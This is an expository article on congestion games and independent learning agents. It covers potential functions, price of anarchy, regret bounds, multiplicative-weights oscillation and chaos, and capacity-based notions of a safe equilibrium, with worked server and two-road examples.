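# Independent learning agents and shared capacity: when congestion games reach a safe equilibrium

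## Congestion games, learning agents and what counts as safe

A congestion game is a mathematical model of agents, such as people, firms or computer programs, that share resources. Each agent picks one or more resources, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it. The economist Robert Rosenthal published the model in 1973. It fits drivers choosing between roads, data crossing network links, jobs going to servers and cars charging at the same station.

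When the agents are programs that learn by trial and error, whoever runs the shared resource has to worry about whether their behaviour will ever settle, and whether the resource can carry the load both before and after that happens. Congestion-game theory mostly addresses whether behaviour settles, and in its basic form it includes no limit on load.

Let c_r(k) be the cost to each user of resource r when k agents use it, and let n_r be the number of agents on r in a given round. An agent's total cost is the sum of c_r(n_r) over the resources it has picked. Capacity is separate from cost and is the largest load a resource can carry safely in one round. An overload is a round in which demand exceeds capacity. For a bridge, the cost is the crossing time, which rises gradually with traffic, and the capacity is the most weight the deck can safely bear, which is not part of the game.

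Agents are usually said to have settled when they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium is pure if every agent picks a single action, and mixed if some agents randomise.

### Rosenthal's potential and three agents on two servers

Rosenthal found a single number that keeps track of every agent's incentive to move. For each resource, add up the cost at one user, at two users, and so on up to the current load, then add the results across resources:

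Φ = Σ_r [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)]

This sum is the cost the agents would incur if they arrived one at a time and each incurred only the cost at the load it met on arrival, not the total cost they actually incur. The order of arrival does not change the sum, so any agent can be treated as the last to arrive.

Suppose an agent moves from resource r to resource s. Its cost changes from c_r(n_r) to c_s(n_s + 1). In the potential Φ, the sum for r loses its last term, c_r(n_r), and the sum for s gains a new one, c_s(n_s + 1), so Φ changes by exactly as much as the agent's cost. (If agents pick whole routes, the terms for any road on both the old and the new route cancel out.) Each move that lowers an agent's cost therefore lowers Φ, so no arrangement can occur twice. With finitely many agents and resources, there are finitely many arrangements, so the moves must eventually stop. They stop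 when no agent can lower its cost by moving, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

Suppose three agents share two servers. Each user's cost on server A is 1, 2 or 3 when it has one, two or three users, and the corresponding costs on server B are 2, 4 and 6.

| Agents on A and B | Each pays on A | Each pays on B | Potential | Total cost | Move that saves money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3 | – | 6 | 9 | A to B, saves 1 |
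| 2–1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | none |
| 1–2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | B to A, saves 2 |
| 0–3 | – | 6 | 12 | 18 | B to A, saves 5 |

From any starting point, single moves lead to 2–1. An agent that moved from A to B would then face a penalty of 4 instead of 2, and the agent on B would face 3 instead of 2 if it moved to A. Garrido-Merchán (2026) calls this the strongest convergence guarantee for agents that do not coordinate in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, but warns that the resting point need not be a good one.

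The argument gives no useful bound on how long the moves take. In their review of earlier work, Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general. This makes it one of the hardest problems in a class of local search problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method.

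The argument also depends on the agents moving one at a time, which learning programs often don't do. Suppose all three agents start on A, where each has a cost of 3. Each would have a cost of only 2 if it were alone on B, so they all switch at once, and each then has a cost of 6. An agent alone on A would now have a cost of 1, so they all switch back. The system keeps alternating between 3–0 and 0–3 and never reaches 2–1.

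Now suppose that A can safely carry only one agent, while B can carry all three. The table stays the same, so the agents still settle at 2–1, which puts A over its limit in every round from then on. In both safe arrangements, 1–2 and 0–3, an agent on B saves money by moving to A. The agents' selfishness wastes no resources here, because the 2–1 split has the lowest total cost of the four. The price of anarchy (total cost at the worst equilibrium over the lowest possible total) is therefore 1 if one counts only pure equilibria.

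The agents' costs don't include the harm from the overload. If a second user on A pushed the cost there above 4, the agents would settle at 1–2 on their own. But overload often harms someone else. An overheated transformer, for example, mostly harms its owner, not the driver whose car drew the last kilowatt. A designer can instead write the limit into the rules, so that agents may switch only to strategies that respect it. The resting point is then a generalised Nash equilibrium.

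### Learning alone and learning together

Unlike the agents discussed so far, learning agents have to find out the cost of using each server. In an early study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) compared agents that learn alone with agents that help one another. Simulated hunters chased randomly moving prey around a grid. Each hunter used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation and favours the actions with higher estimates. Independent hunters learned from their own sightings and rewards. Others shared what they saw, records of successful hunts, or the policies (rules for choosing actions) they had learned.

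When one hunter could catch prey alone, sharing policies or records sped up learning but did not change the hunters' final performance. When a catch required two hunters, those that could sense each other started slowly but eventually reached a level that independent hunters never did. Tan's explanation was that independent hunters "ignore each other", meaning they could not tell a nearby partner from a distant one. But hunters with very short sight learned worse when they pooled their sightings.

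An independent learner updates its behaviour from its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Tan called the alternative "cooperative". "Collaborative learners" is a slightly broader term for agents that share observations, rewards or a training process, even if they act separately afterwards. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) contains a congestion game for collaborative learners. Each agent assigns one unit of demand to one of several resources, and all agents receive the same reward, which is the negative of the sum over resources of squared load divided by capacity. The delay an agent causes others by crowding a resource therefore lowers its own reward, which is not the case for a selfish agent.

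That game is also an example of how loosely researchers use the word "capacity". In its formula, capacity weights congestion but doesn't limit the load. The capacities lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so even a single agent can exceed some of them.

Some learners fit neither description. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier distinguished learners that ignore or are unaware of other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions and try to predict what the others will do. An agent can model others in this way without sharing anything with them. A theorem about independent learners may not apply to such an agent, so this needs to be checked first.

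*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that independent learning is practical because it is simple and scalable and lets engineers reuse code written for a single agent. But single-agent methods assume a stationary environment, one whose rules stay fixed while the agent learns, and this assumption fails when other agents are learning too.

When the agents split 2–1 between the servers, an agent on A has a cost of 2. If the agent on B tries A for a round, the first agent's cost rises to 3, though it did nothing differently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, because the others are updating theirs. An agent's stored experience also goes out of date because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, it came from a combination of policies that no longer exists. The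 proof that Q-learning converges for one agent in a fixed, finite environment does not apply when several agents are learning at once.

The problem is less severe in congestion games. Each agent's environment still shifts, but every improving move by any agent lowers the same function Φ. Most games have no such common quantity.

### Three kinds of private payoff

People use "private payoff" for several different situations. In the mildest, agents cannot see each other's rewards, which is normal for independent learners. Game theorists call a learning rule uncoupled if it does not use the other agents' payoff functions. Garrido-Merchán describes a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showing that no uncoupled rule that is deterministic, runs in continuous time and keeps no memory can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. With randomisation and two rounds of recall, play can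 find pure equilibria wherever they exist. Together the agents hold enough information to compute an equilibrium, but no single agent does. Positive results about simple learners therefore tend to depend on the structure of the game, such as whether it has a potential function.

In a textbook congestion game, however, this kind of privacy hides very little. All users of a server face the same cost, so an agent whose cost on server A is 2 knows that every other agent using A also has a cost of 2.

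That can stop being true when agents value the resources differently. It still holds if one agent's jobs are urgent and every cost counts double for it, because the same moves lower its costs as before. It also holds if an agent has a fixed dislike of server A, since one can add that to the potential as an extra term. But if crowding affects agents at different rates, there is no common c_r to sum, and with three or more resources a sequence of improving moves can lead back to where it began.

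The remaining kind concerns the overseer, the operator or regulator responsible for the resource. An overseer normally sees demand but may not see the agents' rewards or how much each agent values the resource. Suppose it watches the servers sit at 2–1 for a week. If it has the cost table, it can verify that nobody gains by moving. Without the table, the log fits equally well with an equilibrium and with agents that have stopped exploring but could start again tomorrow. The overseer can see that A is over its limit, but it cannot tell whether the overload will go away or how large a charge would shift an agent to B.

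In practice, one of these conditions can hold without the others. The players that Michou and colleagues study see only the costs and loads of the resources they use, so each player's rewards are hidden from the others in the formal sense. But they all share one set of cost functions. A proof for such players does not cover agents with different valuations or what an overseer can infer.

### What converges, and when the resource is safe

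"The agents converge" can also mean several things. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies the agents are using approach equilibrium. Best-iterate convergence is much weaker, because it requires only that the agents come close to equilibrium in some round, and they may move away afterwards. The paper shows that, for one well-known learning rule in two-by-two games, the best round so far approaches equilibrium at a steady polynomial rate, but the average distance from equilibrium over all rounds has no such guarantee.

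Time-average convergence, in its classical form, describes the agents' average behaviour, so it does not belong on that scale. The average can approach equilibrium even if no single round comes close. This often happens when agents have low regret, where regret is how much better an agent would have done with the best fixed action in hindsight. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Each player responds to how often the other has played heads and tails so far. After 20,000 steps, both have played heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50%, yet in every round each plays a predictable action that an opponent could exploit fully.

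Other authors instead average how much an agent could gain by deviating in each round. A small average means that a randomly chosen round is probably near equilibrium, which is more useful to know. This guarantee falls between last-iterate and best-iterate convergence in strength. Michou and colleagues warn that in congestion games such a bound does not directly yield one for the averaged strategies. Their result is for the last iterate. They classify the earlier result of Cui and colleagues (2022) as best-iterate and that of Panageas and colleagues (2023) as time-averaged.

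The time average can be very misleading for a physical resource. In the earlier example, three agents all switch servers at once, so each server's average load over time is 1.5. If each server has room for two agents, that average is comfortably below the limit, but in every round one server is overloaded with three.

Even last-iterate convergence does not guarantee safety if the equilibrium is mixed. Besides the 2–1 split, the server game has an equilibrium in which all three agents choose A with the same probability p. An agent's expected cost is 1 + 2p on A and 6 − 4p on B, and the two are equal at p = 5/6. The method of Michou and colleagues finds symmetric equilibria of this kind, but their theorem is about the probabilities, and the agents still choose at random each round. All three choose A with probability (5/6)³, or in about 58% of rounds. If A has room for only two agents, it is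 overloaded in each of those rounds, whereas the pure equilibrium never overloads it.

The weakest reasonable definition of safety requires only that the equilibrium respect capacity. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines a "safe equilibrium" as a Nash equilibrium that satisfies the constraints, and separates limits on individual agents from limits that all agents must uphold together. Capacity is a shared limit, because no agent on A exceeds it alone. Agents can still exceed capacity in the rounds before they reach a safe equilibrium.

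A requirement of safety on average applies to the whole run, and its strength depends on what is averaged. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the most popular version, a ceiling on expected total safety cost. If the cost is load, quiet rounds can offset dangerous ones. If the cost is 1 for each overload and 0 otherwise, the ceiling limits the expected number of overloads. This can be quite a strong guarantee, because the probability of at least one overload is never greater than the expected number. An expected total of 0.01 over a year, for example, means at most a 1% chance of any overload that year. A ceiling on the rate is much weaker, because even a limit of one overload per thousand rounds would allow an average of about 86 a day in a system that runs a round every second.

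The strictest definition of safety allows no overload at any time, including while the agents learn. In the notation of Wachi and colleagues, the safety cost must stay within its threshold with probability 1 at every step. This is hard for agents that learn by trial and error, because trying an action may itself cause an overload.

Agents that learn separately can stay within shared limits throughout, under some conditions. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents an update rule that does this for potential games and tests it on a routing game with link capacities. A penalty grows without bound as the agents near a limit, and the agents take smaller steps as they get closer. Each agent needs exact information about how its own choices affect both its payoff and the shared limits, which is considerably more than a reward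 signal provides. The agents also have to start from a safe arrangement, and finding one can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. In the example of the three agents and their servers, finding one is trivial because everyone can start on B, at a cost of 6 each.

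## Two parallel roads: when repeated learning settles and when it oscillates

Two parallel roads between the same two towns are enough to show how learning agents can reach an equilibrium or keep missing it. The usual model is a non-atomic game, which assumes so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the traffic. The three agents sharing two servers formed an atomic game, in which every agent changes the load.

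### Pigou's example and the price of anarchy

The economist Arthur Pigou described the classic case in 1920. A wide road always takes an hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour. If half the drivers switched to the wide road, they would still spend an hour, but the rest would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes, the lowest that any split can achieve, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. The equilibrium is worse because drivers on the narrow road ignore the delay they cause one another. A toll could make them pay for that delay.

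No non-atomic routing game with linear costs has a higher price of anarchy than Pigou's network, where it is 4/3. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) cites this bound and the corresponding bound of 5/2 for atomic games.

### What low regret guarantees

The price of anarchy applies to agents that have already reached equilibrium. Regret applies to any history of play. Let c_t(r) be the cost to an agent of using resource r in round t, and let r_t be the resource it picked. After T rounds its regret is

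R_T = Σ_t c_t(r_t) − min_r Σ_t c_t(r)

The three agents that kept switching servers together had high regret. Over two rounds, each had a cost of 3 on server A and then 6 on server B, for a total of 9. An agent that had stayed on A while the other two switched would have had costs of 3 and then 1, for a total of 4. Each agent's regret therefore grew by 5 every two rounds. A low-regret algorithm is one whose average regret, R_T/T, tends to zero whatever the costs are.

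In many congestion games, low regret limits the average cost even if the agents never settle. The argument is short for non-atomic traffic with linear costs. Suppose a road costs each driver px + q at load x, and let y be its load under the best assignment of drivers to roads. If drivers had followed that assignment while congestion stayed as it was, their total cost on this road would have been y(px + q). Since xy ≤ y² + x²/4, this total is at most y(py + q) + x(px + q)/4. The first term is the road's total cost under the best assignment, and the second is a quarter of the total cost the drivers actually incurred on it.

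We can sum this over all roads and average it over all rounds. On average, low-regret drivers have a cost no higher than they would have had on any fixed road, including the one the best assignment gives them. If C is their average cost and OPT the lowest possible cost, then C ≤ OPT + C/4, apart from a term that vanishes over time. So C is at most 4/3 of OPT, the same bound as at equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015) proved in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that bounds obtained by this kind of argument generally carry over from equilibria to agents with low regret.

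In non-atomic congestion games, low regret puts traffic near equilibrium in nearly all rounds, not just on average. This follows from *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014), which showed that the drivers' average regret limits the average gap between the potential function and its minimum. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) had found that how quickly traffic approaches equilibrium depends on the drivers' regret bounds and on how steeply costs can rise. Rounds far from equilibrium become an ever smaller share of the total, but they can keep occurring, and any of them could overload a road.

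### Multiplicative weights, step by step

The best-known low-regret method is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Each agent keeps a probability for every road and has a learning rate ε between 0 and 1. In each round:

1. The agent picks a road at random according to its probabilities.
2. It learns the cost of every road, including those it did not take.
3. It multiplies each road's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost.
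4. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent with ε = 0.1 gives each of two roads a probability of 50%. If the roads have delays of 3 and 1, the agent multiplies the first road's probability by 0.9³ and the second's by 0.9, which gives 0.3645 and 0.45. These rescale to about 45% and 55%, so the agent has shifted towards the faster road without abandoning the other.

The second step requires a lot of information. Krichene and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for road traffic, because agencies and online services already publish delays. An agent that sees only its own delay needs a different method.

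Krichene and colleagues proved that, under multiplicative weights, the actual traffic flows converge to equilibrium if the learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Low regret alone does not guarantee this. If the sum were finite, the updates could become too small for the drivers to reach equilibrium.

*Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) studied atomic games, which can have many equilibria of very different quality. It proved that in almost all of these games, agents with small enough learning rates converge to a pure equilibrium, even if those rates differ. The agents generally avoid mixed equilibria because once one agent stops randomising, the others tend to have a reason to change their choices. In the server game's mixed equilibrium, each agent picks A with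 probability 5/6. If one agent commits to A, each of the others expects a cost of about 2.8 on A and 2.3 on B, so they start to move to B. The mixed equilibrium is less safe in that game because it often puts all three agents on A, which the pure one never does.

### Why large steps overshoot

These results require small or shrinking steps. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose N drivers choose between two roads, and a share x of them takes road one. Road one costs each driver αNx, and road two costs each driver βN(1 − x). The costs are equal at the equilibrium share b = β/(α + β). This split also minimizes total cost, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1, and any extra cost during learning comes from drivers being away from equilibrium.

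Suppose every driver uses multiplicative weights with the same ε and the same probabilities. The share x is then also each driver's probability of taking road one. The update multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost difference between the roads, which is (α + β)N(x − b). Taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = old log-odds − a(x − b), where a = (α + β) · N · ln(1/(1 − ε))

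The number *a* measures how strongly the whole population reacts to a given imbalance. It grows with the number of drivers, the slope of the costs and the learning rate.

Now let x differ from b by a small amount d. Near b, a change of d in the share changes the log-odds by d/(b(1 − b)). The update then subtracts ad. Converting back to shares, the new deviation is

d · (1 − a·b(1 − b))

If a·b(1 − b) is below 1, the drivers approach equilibrium from one side. Between 1 and 2, they overshoot, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, at least while deviations are small. The equilibrium is therefore stable only if a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split (b = 0.5) and about 9.5 for b = 0.7. Chotibut and colleagues obtain the same factor by differentiating the update at b. They also prove that for b = 0.5 the drivers converge from every mixed starting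 split as long as a is at most 8.

Suppose each road takes one extra minute for every 100 drivers on it, and every driver uses ε = 0.3. Then a is 6 with about 840 drivers and 10 with about 1,400. Both populations start with 60% of drivers on road one.

| Round | Share on road one, 840 drivers (a = 6) | Share on road one, 1,400 drivers (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 35.6% |
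| 2 | 52.4% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 16.1% |

Drivers in both populations use the same algorithm. The smaller population is almost at equilibrium after five rounds, but the larger one swings more and more widely until it alternates between about 14.5% and 85.5%. The behavior changes from settling to swinging at about 1,120 drivers.

Suppose each road can safely carry 1,000 cars at a time. At equilibrium, the 1,400 drivers would be within this limit, with 700 on each road. But from round 3 onwards, one road is over its limit in every round, and the load on the crowded road rises towards 1,200. Chotibut and colleagues call the demand at which learning becomes unstable the system's "carrying capacity", which is different from the load the roads can safely carry. In this example, learning becomes unstable at about 1,120 drivers, although the two roads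 together could safely carry 2,000.

### Cycles, chaos and average cost

Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the two roads are identical, the behavior never becomes more complicated than this alternation. The change from one resting point to a cycle of two is called period doubling. The swings approach the extremes as demand grows further, and at a = 20, more than 99% of the drivers move back and forth together. Their average cost is then about 1.97 times the optimum, and it approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible in this game, as demand grows.

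When the roads have different costs, the cycle length keeps doubling, to four, eight and so on, and then the traffic becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues prove that, for any uneven equilibrium split, cycles of every length exist once demand is large enough. Uncountably many starting splits are also "scrambled", meaning that the traffic from any two of them repeatedly comes arbitrarily close together and moves apart. Forecasting which road will be overcrowded next month would then require knowing today's split with impossible precision. At some demand levels two stable cycles coexist, so the same drivers on the same roads can have different long-run costs depending only on their starting split.

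The proofs of chaos for two roads with linear costs also extend to more roads, to polynomial costs and to atomic games with many agents. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) found similar instability in a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. Under these rules, each agent minimises its accumulated past cost plus a penalty for extreme choices.

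They also found that, under some of these rules, a stable equilibrium and chaos exist in the same game. Traffic that starts near the equilibrium returns to it, while traffic that starts further away never reaches it. Passing the stability test therefore shows that the system recovers from small disturbances, but not that it is safe from larger ones.

### What an overseer sees in the averages

Chotibut and colleagues prove that with linear costs the average share on road one converges exactly to the equilibrium share b, whether the traffic settles, cycles or behaves chaotically. This follows from the update formula. In each round the log-odds change by −a(x − b), so over T rounds the deviations x − b sum to the total change in the log-odds divided by −a. The log-odds stay within a fixed range, so this sum is bounded, and the average deviation, which is the sum divided by T, goes to zero as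 T grows.

An overseer of the 1,400 drivers who reads only monthly averages will therefore see 700 cars and a 7-minute delay on each road, exactly as at equilibrium. Both averages are correct, but the overload in every round doesn't appear in either. To detect it, the overseer needs the load in each round, or at least the peak.

Averaging the delay over drivers rather than roads also shows the problem. In each round of the cycle, 85.5% of drivers are on the crowded road, where the trip takes about 12 minutes, while the others need about 2. The average driver spends 10.5 minutes, 50% more than at equilibrium. A driver who picked one road and never switched would average 7 minutes, so the learners' regret is about 3.5 minutes per round. The cycle therefore does not contradict the 4/3 bound, which covers only agents whose average regret goes to zero. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning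 rate does not guarantee that.

### Smaller steps and their price

Smaller steps let the drivers settle. With ε = 0.2 instead of 0.3, the 1,400 drivers have a = 6.2 and settle quickly, which makes the chaos results much less dramatic. Whether this helps in practice depends on who chooses the step size and what they know.

The safe step depends on total demand and on the slope of the costs. An agent that observes only the delay on each road knows neither. It could choose a tiny step to prevent oscillation, but then it would react slowly to changes and could prolong an overload that started for another reason. Suppose road two reopens after a closure while 90% of the 1,400 drivers are still using road one, which puts road one over its limit. With ε = 0.2, the overload is gone after one round. With ε = 0.001, the equilibrium is stable by a huge margin, but the overload lasts for nearly 150 rounds.

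Shrinking the step over time can also take many rounds to work. Chotibut and colleagues note that the standard regret bound for such schedules grows with the largest possible cost, here the longest trip time, which increases with the number of drivers. If all 1,400 drivers took the same road, the trip would last 14 minutes, and the bound on average regret would fall below one minute after about 156 rounds. With 14,000 drivers on the same roads, that would take almost 13,800 rounds, or nearly 38 years of daily commuting. Drivers may settle much sooner than the bound guarantees, and some bounds for learning in games shrink faster, but those also depend on the largest cost. Growing demand can also cancel the effect of the shrinking step. If ε falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds and the population grows as fast as that square root, traffic can stay chaotic forever.

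Simulations suggest that slow convergence is a practical problem. Chotibut and colleagues cite work by Anuja Meetoo Appavoo and others in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant for agents with less information failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

Another remedy is to change the rule instead of the step. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two versions of multiplicative weights that researchers often treat as interchangeable. The exponential version, described above, multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)^cost, while the linear version multiplies it by (1 − ε × cost). In their example, two agents share two identical roads, each with a cost of half its load, and ε is just below 1. When both agents start with the same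 uneven probabilities, the exponential version has a = 10 and almost always ends in a two-round cycle, but the linear version brings both agents almost exactly to 50% in a single round.

The linear version converges to a Nash equilibrium in every atomic congestion game if each agent starts with some probability on every option, because the expected potential falls in every round until the agents' probabilities stop changing. Agents may use different learning rates, but each agent's rate ε must be lower than one divided by the highest cost it could ever face, so that 1 − (ε × cost) stays above zero. In a crowded system, that highest cost again depends on how many others might choose the same option. The 50% that the two agents reach is a mixed equilibrium, so on average they choose the same road in half of all rounds, which overloads it if each road has room for only one agent.

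### Who gains when learning rates differ

When each driver has its own software, someone has to choose each driver's learning rate. Whether traffic is stable depends on the combined response of all drivers, and each driver has almost no effect on that response. A driver who learns more slowly to help stabilize traffic bears the full disadvantage of adapting late but doesn't noticeably reduce the oscillation.

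Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, tested what happens when some agents learn faster than others. They simulated 200 commuters who used Q-learning, as Tan's simulated hunters did, and learned only from their own travel costs. Half started from one place and half from another, and all had the same destination. The average learning rate was 0.2 in every unequal run, but the ratio between the two groups' rates ranged from 5:1 (about 0.33 and 0.07) to 1:5. All agents explored at the same rate, which declined over time. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and they repeated each experiment 40 times with different random seeds.

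One of the networks was a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. The authors calculate that adding a link that takes no time to travel raises total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the optimum stays at 300. With equal learning rates, the agents ended up between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. With unequal rates, the faster group had shorter journeys throughout, and the gap was largest at ratios of 5:1 and 1:5. Total travel time hardly changed, so an overseer who tracked only that measure would have missed the gap.

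The other network was a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling from the west and the east to Central Station. The study compared the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the current network, and a hypothetical one with an additional link from the west to Amstel station. In all three, the price of anarchy is 1. Crowding can make a trip up to twice as long, but the study cannot show whether unequal learning would overload a line, because each line has enough capacity for all the commuters.

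In the two existing networks, total cost eventually reached its equilibrium level at every ratio, although this took thousands of rounds at the most extreme ratios. But on the current network, when eastern commuters learned faster, western commuters ended up with longer journeys than they would have at equilibrium. In the hypothetical network, some runs with unequal rates never reached the efficient outcome. The study's explanation is that the new link interacted with the different learning speeds. Declining exploration may also have contributed, since slow learners could have stopped trying alternatives before their estimates became accurate.

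However, faster learning does not always shorten a driver's delays. In the 1,400-driver cycle, the road with the shorter delay in one round is the crowded one in the next, so a driver who reacts strongly to the latest delays usually picks the wrong road and would do better never to switch.

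## Agents that see only their own payoffs

The low-regret drivers on the two parallel roads learned the delay on both roads after every trip, including the road they had not taken. Most agents observe only their own costs, such as how long a delivery van's route took or how long a program's job ran. They may also have no reason to assume that other agents value the resources as they do, which is a separate and harder problem.

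### Full, semi-bandit and bandit feedback

Suppose a van's route consists of three roads, with delays of 4, 7 and 2 minutes. Under full feedback, the driver learns the delay on every road in the network. Under semi-bandit feedback, the driver learns only each of these three delays. Under bandit feedback, the driver learns only that the trip took 13 minutes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played. When each agent uses a single resource, as in the game with three agents and two servers, semi-bandit and bandit feedback are the same.

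An agent can make up for costs it doesn't see by importance weighting, which means dividing each cost it sees by the probability of choosing that resource. If an agent picks server A with probability 0.2 and finds a cost of 3, it records 15. In rounds when it goes elsewhere, it records 0 for A. Its average record for A is 0.2 × 15 = 3, the true cost. But the records are noisy, especially when the probability is small, so the agent has to keep trying every resource now and then.

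### Learning with and without a centre

With 20 roads, an agent may have up to 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of roads to choose from. Ten such agents have up to 2²⁰⁰ joint choices, too many for any method to learn the value of each one separately. Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, avoided this by learning about each resource instead, which here means each road. The average delay on a road depends only on how many agents use it, so ten agents and 20 roads involve 200 unknown averages.

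They measured progress by Nash regret. In each round, take the agent that could gain most by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, and add up these largest gains:

Nash regret = Σ_t max_i [agent i's expected cost in round t − its lowest possible expected cost against the others' strategies in round t]

Ordinary regret compares an agent's total payoff with what it would have earned by playing one fixed action in every round. Nash regret takes the most that any agent could have gained in each round by changing only its own strategy, and adds up these gains over all rounds. If Nash regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average gain per round goes to zero, so the agents must come close to equilibrium at least once.

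One of their algorithms, Nash-UCB, needs a central authority that sees every agent's feedback and tells every agent what to do. In each round:

1. The centre estimates the cost of every resource at every load from past observations.
2. It lowers each estimate by a bonus that shrinks as observations accumulate, so that unfamiliar loads look attractive.
3. It computes an equilibrium for these optimistic costs by repeatedly making the single switch that improves the potential most.
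4. The agents play that equilibrium, and the centre records the results.

Under bandit feedback, the centre estimates the separate costs by regression, since different trips give different sums of the same unknown costs. Under semi-bandit feedback, with m agents, F resources and T rounds, Nash regret grows at most in proportion to F√(mT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The optimism in the second step makes the centre explore, but it applies to dangerous loads as well as harmless ones.

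In the other algorithm, each agent learns only from its own rewards. It keeps its strategy fixed for a block of rounds and estimates the average reward it would get from each resource. It then shifts its strategy part of the way towards the action that looks best and mixes in a fixed amount of exploration. The agents need no data from one another because, when one agent switches actions, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Each agent's reward estimates therefore also estimate the slope of the potential in the directions it controls. The agents still need a common timetable because they must all keep their strategies fixed during the same blocks.

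When agents learn separately under semi-bandit feedback, the bound on Nash regret grows as T^(5/6) instead of √T. To bring the largest gain down to ε, the central algorithm needs about mF²/ε² rounds, while the separate learners need about m¹²F⁹/ε⁶. With three agents (m = 3), two servers (F = 2), rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the central algorithm needs 1,200 rounds and the separate learners need about 270 trillion, which would take more than eight million years at one round per second. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. These are upper bounds from a proof, and real learners may be far quicker. But a polynomial guarantee like this gives an operator no reason to expect agents to settle within the lifetime of the equipment.

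### Faster rates and what they require

According to Michou and colleagues, Panageas and colleagues (2023) later reduced the average gain from deviating from the order of T^(−1/6), achieved by Cui and colleagues, to T^(−1/5), with agents that also have low regret whatever the others do. Dadi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on the average gain for agents that see only their total cost. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) presents asynchronous and episodic algorithms, with applications to congestion games whose state changes over time.

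The last-iterate result of Michou and colleagues is stronger, because the expected largest gain in round t itself falls as t^(−1/3). Their agents aim for the equilibrium in which everyone uses the same probabilities. Ordinary learners tend to drift away from this equilibrium, so the algorithm adds a fictitious cost for differing from the average agent. Each agent estimates that average from the loads on the resources it uses, so it must observe loads as well as costs and know the number of agents.

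The fictitious cost can raise a learner's actual cost if some agents don't run the algorithm. In an example from the same paper, a learner and another agent choose between two identical links, each with a cost equal to its load. The other agent always takes link A, so the learner should always take B, at a cost of 1. A fictitious cost with a strength of 2 pushes the learner towards imitating its opponent, so it takes A in half of all rounds and its average cost is 1.5. If each link has room for only one agent, A is overloaded in half of all rounds. The paper suggests that an agent could monitor its own regret and drop the fictitious cost if it grows too large.

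Exploration also becomes rarer but never stops. In the paper's example, link B always costs at least two units more than link A, so both agents should avoid it. At the highest exploration setting, each agent still tries B with a probability of at least ½t^(−1/3) in round t, which adds up to about 7,500 visits per agent in the first million rounds. The strategies converge to equilibrium with probability 1, yet the number of visits to B grows without limit. If every visit to B caused an overload, the number of overloads would also grow without limit.

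### When agents differ in how much they mind crowding

All of these algorithms rely on the potential, which requires every user of a resource to face the same cost function. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) examines what still holds when each agent has its own cost function. In the paper's model, each agent picks one resource, and an agent's payoff never rises when more agents pick the same resource.

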